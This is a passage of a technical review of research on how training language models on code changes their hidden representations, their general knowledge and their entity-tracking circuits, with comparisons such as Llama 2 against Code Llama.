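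The General Knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, are the most relevant here. In the additive design, every model received the same 132 billion tokens of text, yet accuracy fell from about 24% without code to about 19% when code made up half the training data. If only exposure to facts mattered, as the frequency thresholds in the previous section suggest for linear maps, adding code should not have reduced accuracy.

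Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller share of text in the training data weakens the models' built-in bias towards linguistic structure. A network of this size may also have too little capacity to predict both text and code well. They measured only behaviour, so their results do not show whether the models lost the facts or still have them but encode or use them differently. With scores as low as 24%, even a small change in how the models handle multiple-choice questions could produce a five-point loss.

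*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports on larger experiments, with models of several sizes pretrained from scratch on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. When the number of tokens was fixed, adding code again reduced performance on knowledge-intensive tasks. But pure code did not directly improve reasoning, and the paper suggests that earlier gains came partly from documents that combine code, prose and mathematics. Petty and colleagues, who left the comments in their code files, speculate that pairing code with an English description may matter for other tasks.

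Changing the data mixture can also affect similar tests in different ways. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares pretraining mixtures with 25, 35 and 45% code. In models with a billion parameters, accuracy on two tests of inference between sentences fell as the share of code rose (correlations of −0.53 and −0.68), while accuracy on a third rose modestly (0.25). These correlations are rough because they rest on only three code shares, and the paper warns that results from small models may not extrapolate to larger ones.

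The mixture can also affect the course of learning. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how language models learn to compare entities. In its controlled experiments, the composition of the data determined which phases appeared and when, and drove the learning of heuristics. Two models may thus reach the same score in different ways, which is another reason to examine their hidden states.

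### Hidden states of models trained only on code

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 networks from scratch at the extreme end of specialization, each on a single kind of text. The networks use the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states. Five learned from TinyStories, a corpus of simple English stories, and five each from Python, C, assembly language and machine code written out as text. The C, assembly and machine-code corpora contain the same 2.8 million functions in three notations. All the networks used the same tokenizer, and after training they all processed the same English sentences.

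From the fifth layer on, the five story-trained networks had an average CKA of 0.90 with one another and about 0.51 with the code-trained networks. Two networks with random weights scored 0.67. The story-trained and code-trained networks therefore represented the sentences less similarly than two untrained networks did, although the untrained figure comes from a single pair. If networks do converge towards one shared representation, models of this size had not begun to do so.

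Parra also estimated how many directions carry a substantial part of the variation in the hidden states, using the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one direction has nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1. For the story-trained networks it rose to about 26 in the course of the layers. For those trained on machine code it stayed at two or three, so almost all the differences these networks register between English sentences lie along a handful of directions. A probe might still find a concept along one of the minor directions, but Parra did not probe for individual concepts such as fear.

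Parra used recordings of brain activity from people reading or hearing English as an external benchmark. A regression predicts the recorded responses from a network's hidden states, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out sentences. On a set of 243 sentences, the story-trained networks averaged 0.122, the code-trained networks 0.069 and untrained networks 0.064. On a second set of 1,000 sentences, the averages were 0.325, 0.266 and 0.274, respectively. Two other datasets showed no reliable difference between training on language and training on code.

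Where this measure distinguishes between networks, those trained on code scored about the same as they had with random weights before training. They also did little better than guessing at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, with 53 to 55% correct, compared with 64% for a network trained on stories.

Missing vocabulary doesn't explain this. The Python corpus contains 98% of the distinct words in the Pereira sentence sets, the source of the 243 sentences, and the machine-code corpus contains 1%, yet both kinds of network stayed near the untrained level. In another test, Parra consistently replaced each content word in the stories with its own invented word. Networks trained on these altered stories matched the brain recordings about as well as networks trained on the originals (0.115 against 0.107). The match seems to depend on how words combine in English, and words that occur only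 in variable names and error messages don't appear in those combinations.

The code-trained layers may still be of some use for English, however. Parra took one network from each code corpus and retrained only its embeddings, the table that gives each token its first vector, on the English stories. The score on the 243 sentences rose by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.002 after the same amount of retraining on the network's own code. Part of the deficit evidently comes from the input vectors. Without the same test on an untrained network, it is hard to say how much the code-trained layers contributed to the recovery.

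These networks trained on about 490 million tokens each, less than 0.5% of what the smallest runs of Petty and colleagues used. The number of passes over the data also varied, from a third of a pass over the assembly corpus to nearly seven passes over a Python corpus full of duplicate files. The results are good evidence that a small network does not learn much of the structure of English from code alone, but weaker evidence about a large code model that also trains on a trillion tokens of prose.

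### Small corpora and probes for particular distinctions

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni tested how easily a probe can read particular distinctions from hidden states, whereas CKA compares whole sets of hidden states. They used nine classification tasks to test their BERT models, both those trained from scratch and those given further training. The tasks covered the sentiment of film reviews and tweets, the toxicity of online comments, and the topics of questions, news items and medical abstracts.

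They trained their probes on only 100 to 1,000 labelled texts and scored them by the area under the learning curve. Using so few labels makes the test stricter, because a probe can then succeed only if the distinction is fairly easy to extract from the hidden states. A probe trained on 100,000 examples might also recover information encoded in a less accessible form.

On film reviews, BERT trained only on reviews scored 84.1, general BERT 81.4, and general BERT with further training on reviews 87.1. The review-only model needed 80 passes over its 18 million words to reach 84.1, and scored only 61.7 after 40 passes. On user comments, where the score measures how well the probe finds the rare toxic ones, BERT trained only on comments scored 18.4, general BERT 23.6, and general BERT with further training on comments 25.9. Training only on narrow data can thus produce a good representation of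 a distinction that matters in those data, but does not always do so.

Across domains the results were mixed, and Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni related them to n-gram coverage. An n-gram is a sequence of up to $n$ words. If $N_t$ is the set of distinct n-grams in the task's texts and $N_c$ the set in the pretraining corpus, coverage is

$$\mathrm{ncvg}=\frac{|N_t\cap N_c|}{|N_t|}$$

For example, the text *the film was dull* contains four single words and three pairs of adjacent words. If, of these, a corpus includes only *the*, *was*, *film* and *the film*, it covers four of the seven, or 57%.

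Coverage had a rank correlation with the change in probe score of 0.74 across all nine tasks and 0.76 across the two-class tasks. These figures apply only to models given general training first and domain training afterwards, so they do not show that coverage predicts what a model trained on domain text alone will encode. A second similarity measure, which accounts for n-gram frequency, had a slightly stronger correlation on the two-class tasks (0.80) but a much weaker one overall (0.57). Coverage also rises with corpus size, and the seven corpora differed greatly in size, so some of the correlation may reflect the amount of data rather than its similarity to the task.

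None of the seven corpora consisted of code, but if the finding also holds for code, extra training would help a general concept most when the comments and documentation use the same phrases as the prose where the concept occurs.

Continued pretraining had little effect on how compact and well separated the clusters of texts were in the hidden states, even where probe scores improved. Training from scratch changed the clusters more. Compactness did not track probe performance in either case, so a particular distinction can become easier or harder for a probe to detect even when the clusters barely change.

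Unlike the benchmark results, this is direct evidence about representations, but it comes from a narrow setting. BERT is a small, old encoder, whereas today's code models mostly generate text. Sorting texts by sentiment or topic is also far simpler than recalling a fact or following an argument.

### A fresh start, a head start or an early mixture

*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* compares the released versions of twelve general models, from BERT to Llama 3.2, with versions trained further on software engineering text and versions trained on that text from scratch. The corpus contains 18.5 billion tokens of bug reports, forum posts and research abstracts, with the blocks of code masked out.

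The released models averaged 62.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of general language understanding. They averaged 61.2 after 3.3 billion tokens of further training, while versions trained from scratch on the same number of tokens averaged 52.5. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the three scores were 71.9, 72.2 and 51.3. Starting from a general model clearly protects general abilities, but the contrast overstates the effect of the domain because the released Llama had also trained on far more text. The versions trained from scratch also used new tokenizers.

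The study also trained four code-focused models further on the corpus, and their SuperGLUE scores rose by about 3.6 points on average. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 went from 56.9 to 64.0. The study attributes these gains to the models' original training having given too little weight to natural language. If so, further training on English text about software can partly make up for that imbalance.

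All of this is inferred from scores, because the study did not measure hidden states. The study also fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it, so a model with a good score may have learned the relevant distinction during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The smaller differences between models are unreliable because the study used a single random seed.

Developers can also mix a little domain data into general pretraining from the start. In 2026, researchers tested this on models with a billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. The domain data were 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs, repeated until they made up 1 to 5% of the total. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the domain alone. These models' loss on unseen domain text was 0.8 to 2.0% lower than that of models given domain data only in fine-tuning, and they forgot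 less of their general training. For chemistry, larger shares of early domain data lowered the final loss on both domain and general text.

The likely reason is that a model which already predicts the domain well changes less during fine-tuning, and so overwrites less of what it has learned. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning stage slowed overfitting but did not make up for the lack of early exposure to domain data. The timing of domain data may therefore matter as well as the amount, and two code models with the same overall mixture could differ for this reason. However, the evidence consists of losses and benchmark scores, and only a comparison of hidden states could confirm that early mixing changes how a model represents general concepts.

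### Network designs tuned to one domain

In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) specialized the network design, whereas the experiments above used general designs and specialized data. They changed the activation functions, the curves that a network applies to individual numbers between its linear steps. In the first phase, they learned the shapes of two activation functions along with the weights on a single dataset. They then discarded the weights, fixed the activation functions, and trained new networks from random weights on the same dataset or a different one. Only 128 numbers carried over from the first phase to the second.

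In experiments with more than 6,000 models of 40 to 120 million parameters, curves tuned to a dataset improved learning on it in all seven cases. Curves tuned on natural language generally also helped with code, and matched the standard curves fairly closely on mathematics questions. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on both language and code. Similar ways of learning therefore seem to suit prose and code, despite their different content, but not the short, formulaic questions in the mathematics dataset.

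Teney and colleagues judged the networks by loss and accuracy and did not examine how they represent any concept. In the experiment that came closest to doing so, they left the layers at their random initial values and trained only the embeddings. On a subset of the mathematics questions, a four-layer network with standard curves then reached 22.3% accuracy, and one with tuned curves reached 39.5%. They take this as a sign that the random layers already contain useful circuits, but they do not identify any. Parra's results with retrained embeddings therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network, since even random layers can support some performance once the embeddings fit them.

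*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) hints that different parts of a network matter for different kinds of data. It first trained models on abstract data generated by simple procedures, then transferred some or all of the resulting weights to the next stage of training. For natural language, transferring the MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately, helped most. For pure code, the attention layers were more important. For code with documentation, transferring all the weights worked best.

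This fits a common view, which Teney and colleagues also mention, that attention handles structural patterns and MLP layers handle meaning. If so, training on bare code would do less to develop the parts of a network that general concepts depend on. But the transfer experiments measure which weights speed up later learning, and a layer can help a model learn prose faster without yet encoding concepts such as fear and truth or facts such as the capital of France.

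## Entity tracking in general models and their code-trained descendants

Experiments with small models can isolate the effect of code, but the models are often too weak for researchers to trace how a general ability works inside them. Researchers can do this in larger released models for entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what is where as a text goes on. A reader uses it to know that the butter in a recipe has moved from the fridge to the pan. The ability isn't specific to programming, but writing correct code requires following the values of variables, so training on code could plausibly strengthen it.

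### The boxes task

In 2023, Kim and Schuster tested whether language models could keep track of objects in boxes. GPT-3.5 had some ability to do this, while GPT-3 seemed to have none. They suspected that training on code explained the difference, but too little was public about the two models' training data to confirm it. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore ran the test on open models and their code-trained descendants.

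Each text describes seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations that change their contents. A shortened version might read: "Box 0 contains the lamp, Box 1 contains the key and the shoe, Box 2 contains the drum. Move the shoe from Box 1 to Box 2. Put the coin into Box 2." Box 2 now contains the drum, the shoe and the coin, which the text never lists together. No operation affects Box 0, so a model can state that box's contents correctly by copying "the lamp" from the opening description.

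About a quarter of the test cases (1,303 of 5,012) concern such unchanged boxes. They need separate scores because a model can get them right by copying the opening description. Meta's first Llama model with 7 billion parameters was right in 97.9% of these cases but in only 0.7% of cases with one operation, roughly what a model would score by always copying.

The table shows percent accuracy for each base model and its code-trained descendant. The averages for changed boxes are calculated from the breakdown Kim and colleagues published.

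| Model pair | Unchanged boxes | Changed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Code Llama, 7B | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
| Llama 2 → Code Llama, 13B | 77.1 → 95.7 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
| Llama 2 → Code Llama, 70B | 99.0 → 99.4 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| DeepSeek → DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | 71.8 → 97.2 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
| Gemma → CodeGemma, 8B | 95.8 → 91.3 | 24.0 → 30.2 |
| Random guessing | 41.1 | 14.1 |

Random guessing means picking up to three objects from those the text has mentioned with the box. Code training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains for Gemma and the smallest Llama 2 were small, and Code Llama 7B still did no better than guessing on changed boxes.

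Some of the improvement may have little to do with tracking. Llama 2 13B got 23% of the unchanged boxes wrong, while Code Llama 13B got only 4% wrong. Copying would have been enough to answer correctly, so these errors suggest trouble with the task format or the long list. Kim and colleagues had already forced every model's output into the required format, which raised Llama 2 70B's overall score from 55% to 62%. The 70B pair gives the clearest evidence on tracking, because both models copy almost perfectly and the code model still scores ten points higher on changed boxes. Its lead grows from 5 points after one operation to 19 after four, as expected if code training improved tracking itself.

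The chat versions of the same models help show how much of the gain from code training could come from handling the test better. On changed boxes, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 24.9%, more than twice as much as Code Llama 7B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 31.8%, slightly more than CodeGemma. Small base models therefore probably have some tracking ability that this test does not bring out. At 13 billion parameters, however, Llama 2 reached only 24.2% with chat tuning, compared with 40.4% with code training. DeepSeek scored 18.9% with chat tuning and 38.4% with code training. Better handling of the test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain from code training.

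### Unequal amounts of code, and the effect of mathematics

The DeepSeek pair shows the largest gain, so it matters whether one model really descends from the other. Kim and colleagues tested version 1.5 of the 7B DeepSeek-Coder base model, which they describe as DeepSeek 7B with further training on code. DeepSeek trained its first Coder models from scratch, so using one of those would have meant comparing two separately trained models.

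The code-trained model therefore descends from the general one but was trained for longer. DeepSeek-Coder received 2 trillion additional tokens, four times as many as Code Llama 7B. Kim and colleagues suggest that this explains why DeepSeek gained 32 points on changed boxes and Llama 2 7B gained only 5. The two families also differ in their original training and their code data, so the comparison does not establish how much code a model needs. The study also did not control for longer training, unlike the experiments in which Petty and colleagues found that code improved performance on a compositional task.

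Training on mathematics, which is also highly structured, did not consistently improve entity tracking. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B with further training on mathematics, scored 47.86% on changed boxes, compared with 45.46% for Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math scored about three points higher than DeepSeek-Coder, but Mistral 7B fell from 28.0% to 19.7% after training on worked solutions to mathematics problems.

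Training on mathematics may still improve entity tracking. Mistral's additional data came to 1.5 gigabytes, far less than Code Llama's 500 billion tokens. The models trained on much more mathematics had already trained on code, which may have given them most of the possible improvement. A fair test would train a general model on hundreds of billions of additional tokens of mathematics and no additional code.

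### The circuit in Llama 7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether tuned models track boxes in a new way or do the same thing better. It examines the internals of the first Llama 7B and three of its descendants, none of which is a code model. Vicuna was trained further on users' conversations with a chatbot, while Goat and FLoat were trained further on the same synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's training adjusted only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), while FLoat's adjusted the whole model.

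They also simplified the task to seven boxes that hold one object each, with no objects moved. The text has the form "The apple is in Box F", and the model has to continue "Box F contains the". Because the object comes before the label in the description and after it in the question, the model cannot just find the same phrase and copy the next word. The task tests binding, the linking of an object to its box. Entity tracking requires binding, but this task does not involve any updates.

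To find the circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching. They ran Llama on a prompt and noted the probability of the correct object, $p_{\text{orig}}$. They then ran it on a second prompt with different objects, labels and question. Finally they repeated the first run, but replaced the signal from one attention head to a later component with the signal from the second run. If $p_{\text{patch}}$ is the probability of the correct object after this change, the score of the path is

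$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}}-p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{orig}}}$$

If the probability of *apple* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, the score is −0.5, so the path matters for the answer. The search started with the heads that directly affect the output, then worked backwards to the heads that feed into those, and so on, finding 90 in total. Dropping those that contributed least left a circuit of 72 of the model's 1,024 heads.

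The circuit works in four steps. When the question is about Box F, one group of attention heads collects information at the point where the description mentions F. A second group, at the F in the question, attends to that mention and detects the correct object's position. A third group carries this position to the last word of the prompt, where the fourth and largest group uses it to find the object and copy that object to the output.

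The model mostly passes a position between the middle steps, such as "third in the list", rather than the name of the box or the object. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying the outputs of these heads from one prompt into another where the correct object had a different position. Llama then tended to name the object at the copied position in the second prompt's list.

They next kept only the circuit's heads in each of the four models and replaced every other head's output with its average. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, both for the circuit from Llama and for a larger one they found by searching Goat.

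| Model | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 66 | 66 | 77 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67 | 65 | 76 |
| Goat 7B | 82 | 73 | 81 |
| FLoat 7B | 82 | 72 | 79 |

The 72 heads in Llama's circuit recover between 88 and 97% of the descendants' accuracy, while random sets of 72 heads recover almost none. In Goat and FLoat, these heads outperform the full Llama model, so arithmetic training improved a circuit that already existed.

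Separate searches in Goat and FLoat each produced a circuit of 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also adds components, but this part of their argument is weaker. They started those searches with 200 candidate heads, compared with 90 for Llama, which explains some of the difference in circuit size. Goat's 175 heads also reach 77% in Llama, more than the whole model, presumably because some of Llama's other heads work against the correct answer. Many of the apparently new heads may therefore have been useful for the task before any arithmetic training.

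Each of the larger circuits contains 54 of the original 72 heads. The absence of the other 18 does not necessarily mean that the tuned models do something different, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that independent searches can return structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation.

### Moving activations from one model to another

Standard activation patching, as *Weight Patching* (2026) explains, involves one model and two inputs, while the version across models involves two models and one input. Prakash and colleagues introduced the cross-model version to find out which step of the circuit had improved. They gave Goat and Llama the same prompt, replaced the output of selected heads in Llama with the output of the same heads in Goat,

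$$a_h^{\text{Llama}}(x)\;\leftarrow\;a_h^{\text{Goat}}(x)$$

and let the rest of Llama finish the computation. Here $a_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ for prompt $x$. They did the same with FLoat.

Replacing only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama to the accuracy of the tuned models. Replacing the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy substantially. These replacements could have failed even if all the models used the same heads for the same steps, because the tuned models might have encoded positions and objects along directions that the rest of Llama could not use. The result is therefore evidence that fine-tuning largely preserved the form of the information as well as the circuit.

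Replacing activations in Llama with those of a better model is less informative about where the improvement began. The heads that fetch the object write the answer almost directly to the output, so replacing their output also brings in the results of the better model's earlier computation. The gain from the position heads is more informative, since Llama still had to find the object by itself. *Weight Patching* likewise treats activation patching as a way to see where a signal flows after other parts of the model have produced it.

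Later work has applied related methods to other tasks. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) studied a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the other person's name. When the researchers moved attention patterns from a fine-tuned model into the original, they found that every head in the original circuit had become better at its function. *Representational Inertia* (2026) instead inserts a base model's activations into its fine-tuned descendant, and finds that this can reverse the fine-tuned behaviour. Both results are consistent with parent and descendant still encoding information in compatible ways.

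All these methods share a weakness. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns that an account of a mechanism can fit every single-site measurement and still be wrong about what happens when two heads change together. The test with all 72 heads at once is less exposed to this problem than the scores for individual paths.

A larger difficulty is that binding is only part of entity tracking. When Kim and colleagues gave FLoat the full boxes task, its accuracy on changed boxes was 5.85%, compared with 4.34% for Llama 7B, both well below random guessing. On unchanged boxes FLoat did worse than Llama, at 89.3% against 97.9%. The improvement that Prakash and colleagues traced is real on their task, but it hardly helps once objects move, so it is not a reliable proxy for whatever code training did to Llama 2.

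### When the boxes change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied updates in Code Llama 13B and in two general models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. They tested whether Code Llama keeps a running record of all the boxes. Probes on the last word of the prompt correctly classified whether an object was in the box the prompt asked about almost 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. The models seem to collect the relevant facts only when the question arrives, instead of updating a full record after each operation.

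To process an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", Code Llama uses four groups of attention heads similar to those Prakash and colleagues found in Llama 7B. The heads that process the instruction are mostly different from those that process the opening description, but both sets pass on positions along nearly the same directions in the hidden state. Gemma gave similar results. The binding mechanism therefore extends to objects added later, in both a code model and a general one.

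Code Llama handles removal differently, and not very well. It marks the removed object itself, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This shortcut does no harm in the original test, where each object occurs only once. Tang, Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which it should fail, for instance by putting a hat in Box 3 and then giving an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. When asked about Box 3, Code Llama left out the hat in 84% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the hat to the answer in about two thirds of Code Llama's failures, which is good evidence that the mark causes the error.

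Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, examined another kind of update, in which two boxes swap their contents. They tested four instruction-tuned general models from the Gemma and Llama families. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy with three boxes, while random sets of heads scored 34%. After the swap, the models kept the original links between boxes and contents instead of rewriting them. When asked about one box, they redirected the question to the other. General models can thus handle updates without specialized code training, although their ordinary training data usually include some code.

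Even much smaller models show some tracking if the test is closer to ordinary reading. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and checked whether a model gave the correct final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Pythia, a family of open general models, reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. People scored 79% on a comparable multiple-choice version. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that earlier work may have needed large, code-trained models more because its boxes task was artificial than because entity tracking requires them.

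Their test is also easier, because the model only has to choose between two locations, not list everything in a box. They did not compare base models with code-trained descendants, and Pythia's training data contain some code. But their results on instruction tuning are directly relevant to the gains from code. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's accuracy by up to 52 points when the model had to write out an answer, but brought no improvement when the researchers compared probabilities instead. Further training can evidently help a model show an ability it already has without improving that ability. Comparing probabilities in Llama 2 and Code Llama could show how much of Code Llama's advantage comes from this effect.

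### A stronger mechanism or a new one

If code training had built a new mechanism, Code Llama might track boxes in a way that Llama 2 does not. Tang, Zhao and colleagues partly tested this by measuring how far a removed object dropped in the ranking of possible next words. They found signs of the same shortcut in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which they class as models without code pretraining, but not in Llama 2 7B. The shortcut therefore probably does not come from code training.

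It is harder to say whether Code Llama inherited it from Llama 2. Most of the other models tested, including ones from the unrelated Qwen and Gemma families, showed it too, so language models may tend to find this solution independently.

The main contrary evidence comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025). They object that earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do, so there was little need for training to build anything new. They therefore fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly, and compared the circuits during fine-tuning. The circuits' components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because replacing one component also replaces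 all its connections. Still, a model can evidently learn a task by changing the connections between existing components, which does more than strengthen the old mechanism but doesn't create a wholly new one.

This objection applies to Code Llama more than to Goat. Llama 7B already solved two thirds of the static binding problems before its arithmetic training, whereas Llama 2 13B was barely better than guessing on changed boxes before its code training. But Wang and colleagues trained their models directly on the tasks they tested, while Code Llama's developers trained it on code in general, so there is less reason to expect Code Llama to have a circuit built specially for boxes.

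The evidence favours the view that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism for binding, since the same heads, the same positional information and compatible activations all survive it. That evidence comes from arithmetic and chat training, so applying it to code is an inference. Whether fine-tuning also strengthens an existing mechanism for updates is still an open question. To settle it, researchers could trace the circuit for moved objects in Llama 2 13B, keep only those heads in Code Llama 13B, and patch activations between the two models. They would also need to compare individual features, because a head can contain several changes at once.

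## Changes in the geometry of hidden states

A code model may keep its parent model's direction for fear but place fear differently among its other concepts, for example closer to words about errors and warnings. The patching experiments could not detect such a change, because they tested whether one model could use another's signals in a single task. Detecting it requires comparing the geometry of several concepts, ideally in models from the same family. Few studies have done this for code models, and much of the evidence therefore comes from mathematics models, chat models and lightly tuned general models.

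### Steering vectors in related models

A steering vector works only if later layers respond to its direction in the right way. If a vector made for one model also works in a related one, the two models probably share that direction, at least in part. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They froze a model's weights, added one vector to the hidden states at each layer, and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, the vectors raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% from training all the weights.

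They then moved the vectors from one model (the donor) to another of the same width and depth (the recipient), and scored the result as

$$g=\frac{A_{\text{donor}}-A_0}{A_{\text{own}}-A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the recipient's accuracy without vectors, $A_{\text{own}}$ its accuracy with vectors trained for it, and $A_{\text{donor}}$ its accuracy with the donor's vectors. A score of 1 means the donor's vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative score means they lower its accuracy. For example, if a recipient gets 20% without vectors and 40% with its own, a score of 0.74 means it gets 34.8% with the donor's.

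| Donor → recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Instruct → Base | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Math → Base | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 |

The base and mathematics models are the closest to a matched pair, since neither is instruction-tuned. Vectors from each model helped the other at both sizes. This would be unlikely if training on mathematics had replaced the relevant directions with unrelated ones, because random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions. "Largely" seems too strong, because nine of the twelve transfers achieved less than 40% of the gain from the recipient's own vectors.

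The only harmful transfer is from the 7B mathematics model to the 7B instruct model. Both descend from the base model but through different training, so the difference between them may combine changes from two separate stages. But the same transfer between the 1.5B models scored 0.31, so this can't be a general rule.

A successful transfer does not require a shared concept of mathematical reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector for the preceding layer favoured words about procedure, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". Related models might benefit from the same push towards a useful opening or style even if they represent the mathematics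 differently. The vectors may also help by making the output less random. Without any vectors, the same model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most probable token instead of sampling.

The exact direction does seem to matter, though. At layers 14 and 15, replacement vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the originals worked less well. Partial transfer is therefore reasonable evidence that the directions are partly shared.

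One of the models Sinii and colleagues tested was specialized in mathematics, but none was specialized in code, so their results do not show whether a direction for fear or truth would survive training on code. A direct test would be to compute a fear vector in the Qwen2.5-7B base model, add it to the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B base model, and compare its effect with that of a fear vector computed in the coder model. Computing vectors for several emotions in both models would also show whether the angles between them had changed.

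### Llama 2 and Code Llama

Few studies directly compare a general model with its code-trained descendant. One such comparison gave a CKA of 0.995 between Llama 2 and Code Llama on general questions. In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) compared the 13-billion-parameter versions of these models on programming problems. They split each problem into parts, such as the English description, the function header and the solution code. They averaged the last-layer hidden states for each part, then computed the cosine similarity between these averages, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

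The similarity averaged 0.77 in Code Llama and 0.66 in Llama 2 over all parts. It was 0.84 in Code Llama and 0.72 in Llama 2 between whole prompts and their solutions, and 0.65 in Code Llama and 0.47 in Llama 2 between English descriptions and solutions. Every similarity Gupta and colleagues report is higher in Code Llama, including those between parts with no special connection, though they suggest that Code Llama programs better because it keeps a problem and its solution close together.

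A shift shared by all hidden states could produce this pattern. Suppose *fear* has the hidden state (1, 0) and *loop* has (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If training adds (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. The distance between them has not changed, nor have their positions relative to any other concept that shifted by the same amount. CKA would not change either, because it subtracts the mean first.

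Dividing $1-\cos$ for one kind of pair by its average over all pairs roughly corrects for such a shift. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1-\cos)$, so this ratio compares the squared distance for that kind of pair with the average for all pairs. The table gives this ratio, calculated from the published averages.

| Parts compared | Llama 2 | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and solution | 0.82 | 0.70 |
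| English description and solution | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Two English descriptions | 0.50 | 0.61 |

After this correction, prompts and solutions are still closer in Code Llama, but the distance between English descriptions and solutions has hardly changed. The descriptions have moved slightly further apart from one another, perhaps because writing code requires finer distinctions between tasks. These figures are based on rounded averages from a single layer, so small differences mean little. All the texts are also about programming, and even the English descriptions contain few of the general concepts relevant here.

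Researchers call hidden states anisotropic when most of them point in similar directions. Gupta and colleagues suspect that specialization makes a model more anisotropic as it loses the ability to generalize, but they leave the question open. High anisotropy alone does not indicate code training. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average similarities between unrelated pieces of code that stay above 0.74 in CodeLlama and above 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder at every depth. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) also finds similarities above 0.85 in the middle layers of general multilingual models, although one model dips to 0.57. The two studies used different inputs, so we cannot compare their figures to determine what code training changed.

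No published study seems to have compared a general model with its code-trained version on the directions of several general concepts or on the anisotropy of ordinary prose. The CKA result suggests that the overall arrangement of hidden states changes little, while the cosine similarities suggest a shift that may be mostly common to all of them. Neither measure would show whether particular concepts had moved closer together, such as the concept of fear and that of error messages.

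### Brain recordings as a reference

Comparing two models shows how much their geometry differs, but not whether the difference relates to the subject of the specialized training. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore used brain activity as an outside reference in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They made six "experts" from each of three general models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 14B), specializing in sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social or abstract content. One set received only a system prompt telling the model to focus on its subject, and the other was lightly fine-tuned with LoRA on roughly 16,000 to 55,000 examples per expert.

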